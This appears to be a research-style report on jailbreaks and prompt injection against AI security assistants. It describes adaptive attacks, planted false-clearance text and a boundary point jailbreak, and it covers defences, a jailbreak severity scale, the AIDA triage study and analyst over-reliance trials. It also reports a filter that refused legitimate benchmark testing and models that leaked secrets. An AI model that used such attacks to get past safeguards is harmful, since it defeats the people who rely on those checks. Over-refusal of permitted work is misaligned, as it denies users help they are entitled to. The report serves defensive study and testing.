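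Much of Anthropic's reply concerns how little an attacker would gain. Its position is weaker on the separate question of whether the safeguard failed. Anthropic later described the reported behaviour as routine defensive work, which is right for finding and fixing simple flaws. But its own categories class exploit writing as high-risk dual use, which the filters are supposed to block. If the model wrote an exploit, the safeguard failed once, even if nobody needed Fable to attack that flaw.

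Commerce first authorised release to certain trusted partners, then dropped the restrictions on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the controls "are withdrawn" and that the models no longer needed a licence. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export control term for the danger that a product reaches the wrong people. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day, 19 days after switching it off, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

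In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government on a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is little guide to how well the filter would block a new one. When the filter blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Opus is less capable, but in Franco's tests jailbreaks on cybersecurity requests succeeded far more often against it than against Fable.

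Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary process in an executive order from June. The order lets developers show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners get it early.

### Rating the severity of a cyber jailbreak

In June, the two sides had no shared measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft scale in July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own scale in November 2026. The Forum's members had already published risk frameworks that name advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

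Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the November framework to CVSS, the security industry's scoring system for software flaws. The framework has four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood.

- **Capability gain** is what the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have. It scores 0 if existing models or tools do the job as well, and 3 if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as a model with no safeguards. A jailbreak that produces an ordinary flood of traffic against a website scores 0, because criminals already sell that service.
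- **Capability scope** is the range of tasks the jailbreak unlocks. A technique that works for one action or target and can't be adapted scores 0. One that works without redesign in at least two unrelated kinds of attack scores 3.
- **Ease of deployment** is how little skill and attention the jailbreak demands. It scores 0 if an expert has to keep steering the model, and 3 if a beginner can set off an automated attack with little effort.
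- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. It scores 0 if finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special equipment, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how low or high that rating can be. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new therefore can't get a high rating, however easy it is.

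Suppose a tester gets a code-review assistant to write working exploits for website flaws. The exploits are as good as the same model would write without safeguards, and no other public tool can match them. The technique works on any website, but not for malware or any other task. The tester needed privileged access to find it and has to correct the model at every stage. Months later, somebody packages the technique in a program and posts it online. A year after that, free models can write the same exploits when asked.

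| Criterion | When the tester finds it | After someone posts the program | After free models catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The jailbreak is no more powerful in the second column than in the first, but its likelihood scores rise from the bottom of the scale to the top. A quick repair is most useful during this period. In the last column, the assistant writes the same exploits as before, but the jailbreak's score is near the bottom of the scale. The Forum warns that a score of 0 doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and leaves such cases to a company's ordinary policies and security procedures.

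Anthropic's draft treats time the same way. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that found Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, while one that finds it today rates zero because every scanner detects it. The two systems are very similar, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic helped write the second. Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers may raise the calculated rating, for example if the jailbreak has no quick remedy, but may never lower it.

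A moving baseline makes sense for estimating how much one jailbreak adds to the world's danger. Trim's guide told readers which other models to try when Claude refused, so attackers do look for alternatives. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, makes a similar point in the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models. But the baseline also means that a developer's jailbreaks are rated less severe whenever a rival releases a capable model with poor safeguards. The framework therefore favours Anthropic's defence in June that GPT-5.5 could do the same. If that was true, the Amazon technique would score 0 for capability gain, and the exploit would change the score only if other models could not produce it.

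In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, decide alone when to fix them and don't promise to act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he has seen this firsthand. A shared scale would make the disagreements easier to state, but someone would still have to decide the score when the researcher rates a technique 3 and the developer rates it 1.

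The framework has a further gap for security assistants because it measures what an attacker gets from the model. A false claim that makes a triage tool dismiss an alert gives the attacker no new technique, so it would presumably score 0, even if it was the reason nobody stopped the attack. Microsoft's approach suits those cases better because, according to Kumari in *Explained*, it judges an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained access to data or set off an automated action. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

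### Who should get the help

Developers can handle high-risk requests in two main ways, by refusing everyone or by checking who is asking and helping those who pass.

Checking who users are directly addresses the problem of the hospital employee and the thief, because it relies on evidence from outside the conversation. Since February 2026, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber has let security professionals verify their identity in return for fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and Mythos to a smaller group, and says it will keep blocking high-risk work on Fable until it has better access controls.

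A verified identity shows only who opened the account, and Trim's $4 purchase shows that access can later pass to someone else. A well-funded espionage group could also register a real security firm to pass the check. Nor does an identity check show that the user has permission to test a particular system, which would take a contract or proof of ownership for each target. These requirements are hardest on people without an employer to vouch for them, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software.

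Refusing everyone avoids these checks but turns away people doing legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks some requests it would prefer to allow. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic had already said in June that many users found the safeguards too broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judges Fable's filters "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other leading model. After Fable's return, Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* argued that the margin now covers clearly benign uses, in response to a bypass it considered minor at most.

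*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before its withdrawal, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100% on ProgramBench and varied on other benchmarks. The testers were professionals with no harmful purpose, so the filters were blocking legitimate work. However, these figures don't show how often the model would refuse security staff, who ask different questions. A fallback also disrupts the user's work less than a refusal, since a weaker model still answers.

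Even a good filter can produce many false alarms when few requests come from attackers. Suppose a service gets 10,000 cybersecurity requests a day, ten of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 5% of everyone else's will stop about ten attackers' requests and 500 legitimate ones. Suppose the developer then makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 99.9% of the attackers' requests and 15% of the rest. It will block about 1,000 more legitimate requests every day to stop one more attacker's request roughly every 11 days.

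That tradeoff could be worthwhile if the one request would have produced an attack that nobody else could build, but terrible if the attacker can get the same help from a free model. Its value depends on the capability gain, which developers, governments and outside researchers were still disputing in November.

When a company buys a security assistant, the developer of the underlying model often deals only with the vendor and may see thousands of analysts' requests arrive through a single account. The developer can verify the vendor, but only the vendor and its customers can check who is writing the prompts.

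## Defences and how to test them

An attack on a security assistant succeeds only if the attacker finds wording that works, no safeguard recognises the text as manipulation, the model treats it as an instruction or a fact, and the model's wrong answer leads to a wrong action. Defenders can intervene at each of these points.

### Why fixed prompts flatter a defence

Many published results for defences come from fixed tests, whose attack prompts predate the defence. Suppose there are ten ways to word a false claim that the security team has cleared an alert, and a public test set contains nine of them. A developer builds a filter that blocks all nine and reports an attack success rate of zero. The figure is correct for that test set, but an attacker whose text fails will try the tenth wording. Developers can also fit a defence to a public test without meaning to, by keeping whichever changes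 improve the score.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence's design, using methods that included gradient search, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Human testers succeeded in every scenario where they were used, while fixed attacks, which were not tuned to the defence, succeeded in none.

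The researchers spent a lot of effort on each defence, so their attack success rates indicate whether a determined attacker can get through, not how often a casual attempt will. A defence that makes an attack take a week instead of a minute is still worth having, but a buyer can learn very little from a near-zero success rate on fixed prompts.

### Keeping attacker-written data apart from instructions

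The easiest way to separate trusted and untrusted text is to label each piece with its origin. Spotlighting, a well-known method, marks untrusted text before the model reads it. Choi and colleagues recommend something similar for malware analysis, where the tool that extracts evidence from a file would also record which strings the file's author controlled. A digital signature the tool had verified would then have a different label from a company name anyone could have typed. This requires little more than some extra text and a better extraction tool. However, the model still has to act on the labels, and the tags in Pandey and Bhujang's logs stopped only some of the planted text.

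Developers can also train a model on which source to obey. They build examples in which a document contains a planted instruction, and reward the model for carrying on with the user's task. The developer bears most of the cost, and a company that rents a model can't do much of this training itself.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences, including Spotlighting, several detectors and a model trained to resist injection. Fixed prompts rarely succeeded against the strongest defences, but the success rate reached 50% when an outside program revised the attack text based on earlier results. The researchers attribute this to training examples that cover too few attack strategies, and to most defences judging each incoming text separately instead of checking whether the agent's next step still serves the user's task.

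Checking an agent's actions against its assigned task would catch an agent that starts emailing passwords during a log review. It would help much less against a false claim of clearance, because an assistant that reads the claim and wrongly closes the alert is still doing its assigned task of triage.

The strictest approach is to design the system so that untrusted text can't trigger an action, however the model interprets it. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) lists such designs as a separate family of defences, alongside structured queries and training. In one version, a model with no tools reads the untrusted text and returns only a value from a fixed list, which ordinary code uses to select the next step.

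*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version in daily use. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's security operations centre and built an assistant there over 14 months. The assistant can call only a fixed set of functions, and software checks the arguments of each call. All the functions are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the centre's systems. Read-only access also means that the assistant can't isolate an infected computer, so a person has to do it, even in the middle of the night.

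A triage model still has to base its verdict on text that the attacker wrote, so it can be wrong even if it can return only "malicious", "suspicious" or "benign". Separation therefore defends well against commands planted in that text, but only partly against false statements.

### Recognising manipulation

Refusal training remains the main safeguard against users who want attack code. But it can't prevent a false benign verdict, and making it stricter helps attackers who want a refusal, as whoever wrote the GuardBreaker comment apparently did.

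A classifier that filters the model's output has an advantage against persuasive prompts because it doesn't have to detect the tactic. Working attack code is the same code whether the user flattered the model, claimed to be a professor or just asked.

The best recent evidence for checking outputs comes from research on a different problem, keeping secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker model revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to make other models reveal secrets the researchers had given them. Across nine set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked every secret under their default safety settings, the first two within ten rounds. The only defence that held was ordinary application code that checked each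 answer before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

That result doesn't carry over directly to triage, because a program can search for a known secret, but no string of characters distinguishes a false "benign" verdict from a true one. The result does suggest using ordinary code to check whatever it can, such as whether a log record that the model cites exists.

Other detectors look for the manipulation itself. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, students attacked a small Italian model, and GPT-5 then judged from the users' side of 91 successful attacks whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. The paper reports that GPT-5 spotted 65.9% of them, and 78.0% when its prompt included a list of jailbreak techniques that covered persuasion. It was much worse at naming the techniques. Even for the seven broadest families, its average recall with the list was only 0.26.

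The test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything an attack would have scored 100%. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because honest users also try to persuade the model. An analyst may well mention a deadline, cite the head of security and thank the model, all in one message.

Persuasive text is more suspicious inside a log or a file, since a field such as a browser name has little reason to contain it. A pipeline could look for text that addresses a reader or describes the surrounding material as harmless, and raise the alert's priority when it finds any. The pipeline should still analyse the file, because skipping it would give the attacker the same result as inducing the model to refuse. This check would still miss a cover story written as ordinary product information.

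### Making the search expensive

Automated search needs many attempts, so a provider can hinder it by limiting the number allowed. The limit is easy to impose, and the legitimate users it inconveniences are mostly heavy ones, such as a company that sends thousands of alerts an hour through one account.

A provider can also look for the pattern that repeated jailbreak attempts leave. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack on the classifiers that guard a model. The attack needed about 660,000 queries to develop one jailbreak. At 1,000 queries a day per account, that would take 660 accounts one day, or one account nearly two years.

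The attack also set off a large number of classifier flags, which the researchers say would get the user banned from many systems under realistic conditions. They doubt that a defence which examines one exchange at a time could fully prevent it, but suggest that monitoring requests in batches may detect it. Dheekonda and colleagues point to earlier work that detects algorithmic attacks on hosted systems from patterns in inputs and outputs.

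The remaining option is to give the attacker less information. The automated attack on Claude Code and CodeRabbit depended largely on reading each rejection, so a project could show detailed reviews only to its maintainers. Honest contributors would then have to ask a person why the automated reviewer had rejected their work, which is a real burden for a volunteer project.

Hiding scores and explanations won't stop every jailbreak search, since some attacks need only the final decision to block or allow a prompt. Without the scores and explanations, attacks need more queries, which makes query limits and monitoring more useful.

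Limits and monitoring don't stop an attacker from practising on a private copy that has neither. Limits also do little against a single well-written prompt. Franco's persuasion attack got harmful answers from Fable 5.1 on 7.6% of requests, using a single prompt for each. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, although verified access makes each account harder to get.

### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

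The defences described so far try to stop the model from giving a wrong answer, while workflow rules limit what can happen after it gives one. Most of these rules are ordinary code, so a persuasive prompt can't override them.

If the model doesn't return a valid verdict, the pipeline should treat the file as unchecked and send it to a person. This includes refusals, empty or malformed replies, and files too long for the model to read in full. Sending these files to a person removes most of what an attacker gains by inducing a refusal. To overwhelm the analysts, an attacker could still send thousands of files that trigger refusals, so the team also needs an alarm for a sudden rise in refusals.

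**A benign verdict must cite evidence.** The evidence should come from records that the sender could not have written. If a log entry contains a claim that a test was under way, the assistant should have to find that test in the company's own schedule before closing the alert.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly models do without such a rule. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of which came from attacks. The model could search the network's logs before deciding. The researchers organised its work in five common ways, and every version dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

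The model often dismissed an alert simply because a search found nothing. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned some. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own decision in the same conversation made its decisions less accurate. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong ones.

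Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which makes an alert harder to dismiss. It works in rounds:

1. One agent plans the searches, another runs them, and the first then commits to a proposed verdict.
2. A third agent receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the reasoning behind them, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
3. A judge decides, or orders another round to find specific missing evidence. It may dismiss the alert only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

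AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts, or roughly 230, to analysts. Attacks made up 18.0% of all alerts, so only about 12 of those sent to analysts were false alarms.

There are good reasons to expect AIDA to perform less well in practice. The researchers designed it after studying mistakes on the same alerts they used to test it. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample, so escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false alarms. The experiment shows that a stricter procedure can correct a model's tendency to dismiss alerts too easily. It didn't test resistance to deception, because nobody planted persuasive text in the logs. Any such text would have been part of the evidence given to both the judge and the agent that challenges the verdict.

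**A conventional detector runs alongside the model.** It matches known attack patterns and doesn't understand prose, so a cover story can't persuade it. If the model misses 15% of attacks, the detector misses 30%, and their errors are independent, both miss only 4.5%. But the same change to a file can defeat both, as Choi and colleagues showed with some files, so the real figure would be higher.

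Only ordinary code should combine the two results, and it should escalate the item if either is positive. If the detector's output goes into the model's prompt instead, a false assurance from the detector can make the model less careful. Liu and Gao tried several ways of preventing this when models reviewed code. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify worked on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. Having the model check each claim against the code in a separate request, then giving the final reviewer a list of the claims that failed, worked better. Accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 percentage points for one model on 300 unseen pairs of functions. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant.

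**The model should be allowed to raise an alert's priority, but not to close the alert or lower its priority below the level the detection system assigned.** Choi and colleagues point out that analysts usually start with files marked "malicious", so downgrading a file to "suspicious" delays its review even though nobody has called it harmless.

A model that can only raise priorities may raise too many, which makes the queue of urgent work longer. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) found that every model it tested tended to overstate the urgency of software vulnerabilities, which wastes the time of the people who fix them. If half the queue is marked urgent, the ranking no longer helps them decide what to fix first.

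### How far analysts rely on the model

All these rules send work to people, so they depend on people noticing when the model is wrong. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Microsoft ran on its own phishing agent. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, gave 167 professional analysts a queue of 25 emails each. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and its reasons for each email, and a third got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved.

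The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono invented some. For a malicious email, he replaced the agent's verdict with "not malicious" and added a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI.

The analysts had reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right, and in the trial that was true. But that figure came from ordinary mail. It doesn't apply to mail written to deceive the agent, and an analyst can't tell from the verdict which kind of mail it is.

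The agent's verdict had little effect on analysts when it called a harmless email malicious. Of the analysts who saw the verdict, 54% agreed with it, while 48% of those working without AI made the same mistake.

Bono argues that the agent should close emails it judges benign, because analysts tend to agree with those verdicts anyway and showing them the emails has little benefit. The trial found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of analysts' time, which is apparently the basis of the figure in Microsoft's announcement. The 6.5 figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes and closes benign emails by itself, and 83% of the gain comes from closing them. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious mail, the factor falls to 3.1.

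Judging by the trial's numbers, review seems to be worth more than Bono allows. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the team finds 70% of all malicious emails. If analysts also read the emails that the agent cleared, they catch 54% of the malicious emails it missed, and the total rises to 81%. Whether those 11 points are worth the time depends on how many harmless emails analysts have to read to get them, and on whether attackers have started writing emails to fool the agent.

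Hiding the agent's verdict from the person who checks the agent's work may also be an easy improvement. Analysts who did not see the verdict missed far fewer of these emails.

Less experienced people may be easier to mislead. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts judged emails or network traffic with and without a model's help. The help improved their results overall, but they accepted confident suggestions more readily whether or not the model was right. The evidence is thin because each person judged only two or three items with help, and the study used older models, Llama 2 and GPT-4.

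For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security staff from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance on models the most serious of five risks. A few admitted that they didn't always check a model's output, and one manager said over-reliance starts when "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Most wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. Many also wanted models to explain their answers, but one engineer had noticed that the explanations could sound convincing even when the model was wrong, which is a good reason to show the underlying records as well.

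Banstola and colleagues' assistant attaches a screenshot of each lookup so that analysts can check it, and the researchers believe this ease of checking was the main reason people accepted the tool. In more than 90% of cases, analysts reused its output in their final reports. That could mean that the output was good and easy to verify, or that analysts had stopped verifying it. A trial with planted errors would show which explanation is right.

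### A queue of 10,000 alerts

An invented example shows how much analyst time the closing rules require. A team receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are malicious. Injected text causes the assistant to close 15 of the malicious alerts. The assistant handles the rest correctly, so it flags 85 alerts and closes 9,915. Analysts need three minutes to review each alert.

The table compares four rules. Under the third, the assistant may not close anything that matches the team's precise attack signatures. We assume these signatures match ten of the 15 hidden attacks and 400 harmless alerts.

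| Rule | Alerts that people read | Hours of work | Hidden attacks that reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant closes alerts and nobody checks | 85 | 4 | 0 of 15 |
| People audit one closure in five, at random | 2,068 | 103 | 3 of 15 on average |
| The assistant can't close alerts that match a precise signature | 495 | 25 | 10 of 15 |
| The assistant can't close anything | 10,000 | 500 | 15 of 15 |

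Forbidding all closures prevents all 15 mistakes, but it leaves 10,000 alerts in the queue. If the team has only 103 hours, its analysts will read the 85 flagged alerts and about a fifth of the rest. They will reach three of the hidden attacks on average, the same as with the audit. If they read the rest in the assistant's priority order, they may reach none, because the injected text has put those attacks at the bottom. The ban helps only if the team has enough staff to read the alerts left open, or a better way to sort them.

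The audit is more useful than a catch of three out of 15 suggests. The chance that a one-in-five sample misses all 15 is 0.8^15, or 3.5%, so the team will almost certainly find at least one. It can then search every closed alert for similar text and reopen the matches. The audit is much less effective against a single careful intruder, because it would miss one hidden attack 80% of the time. It also takes time, during which the intruder is inside the network. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees asked for response plans for attacks on language models, and such a plan could sensibly include this kind of search.

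A person can still miss an attack that reaches them. If Bono's rates applied here, auditors would recognise on average 1.6 of the three attacks if they saw the assistant's verdict and 2.5 if they didn't.

The third rule seems to offer a lot of benefit for little extra work because the example assumes good signatures. In a real queue, the team would have to measure how many harmless alerts those signatures match. The rule also works well with an audit of the alerts the assistant is still allowed to close.

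### Testing a deployed assistant

A test should cover the whole product, because a model may resist an attack in a chat window but fail inside a pipeline, or the other way round. The tester plants text where a real attacker could, such as in a web request or an uploaded file, and lets the product collect it in the usual way. The tester should replace any tool that can make changes with a harmless stand-in. The result depends mainly on what happened to the alert, so the attack succeeded if the software closed the alert even though the model wrote "suspicious".

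Each malicious item should appear in three versions: without added text, with neutral text of the same length, and with the attack. The neutral version shows whether the attack's wording matters or any extra text would have the same effect. The test should also include harmless items, some with true claims of authorisation, because otherwise an assistant that escalates everything would get a perfect score. The tester should report false alarms and the extra hours of work alongside the attack success rate.

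The attacks should include a fixed set of persuasive texts, so that results can be compared, and an automated search tailored to the defence. People who know the product should also try to break it, since human attackers did well in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The search should get the same feedback a real attacker would. For planted text, testers should develop the attack on a copy of the system and then try it once on a fresh one. Software now does much of the preparation. Dheekonda and colleagues say theirs cuts it from weeks to hours, though they are describing their own company's product.

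A test report should state how many tries the attacker had on each item, which model wrote the attack text and how much the search cost. Success rates after one, ten and 100 tries are more useful than a single figure. The report should count refusals, malformed answers and lowered priorities separately. If a model judges the summaries, people should also label a sample that includes both harmless and malicious items, so that readers can see how often the judge is wrong in each direction.

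Small tests can't support strong claims. When no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 trials without a success, and the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested.

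The team should repeat the test whenever the model, the system prompt or the software that prepares the data changes. Rerunning the old items shows whether anything has become worse. If 20 of 500 attacks succeed only on the new version and five only on the old one, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in 1,000.

Old test items also become less useful as developers train against them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) propose a way to renew them. Their program runs existing attacks on four small open models, keeps the prompts that work best, and uses those to test other models. The harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, succeeded 18.4% of the time on average when sent unchanged. The program's prompts, built from the same requests, succeeded up to 81.8% of the time on models that were not used to select them.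 The researchers also tested four single-message attacks separately, and Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts transferred best, at 69.9%.

Updating a test set doesn't replace searching for attacks against the defence in use, because the set is still fixed once the test begins. Analysts need testing too. Each month, a team can put a few harmless imitation attacks into the live queue, each with a false benign verdict attached, and count how many its analysts catch.
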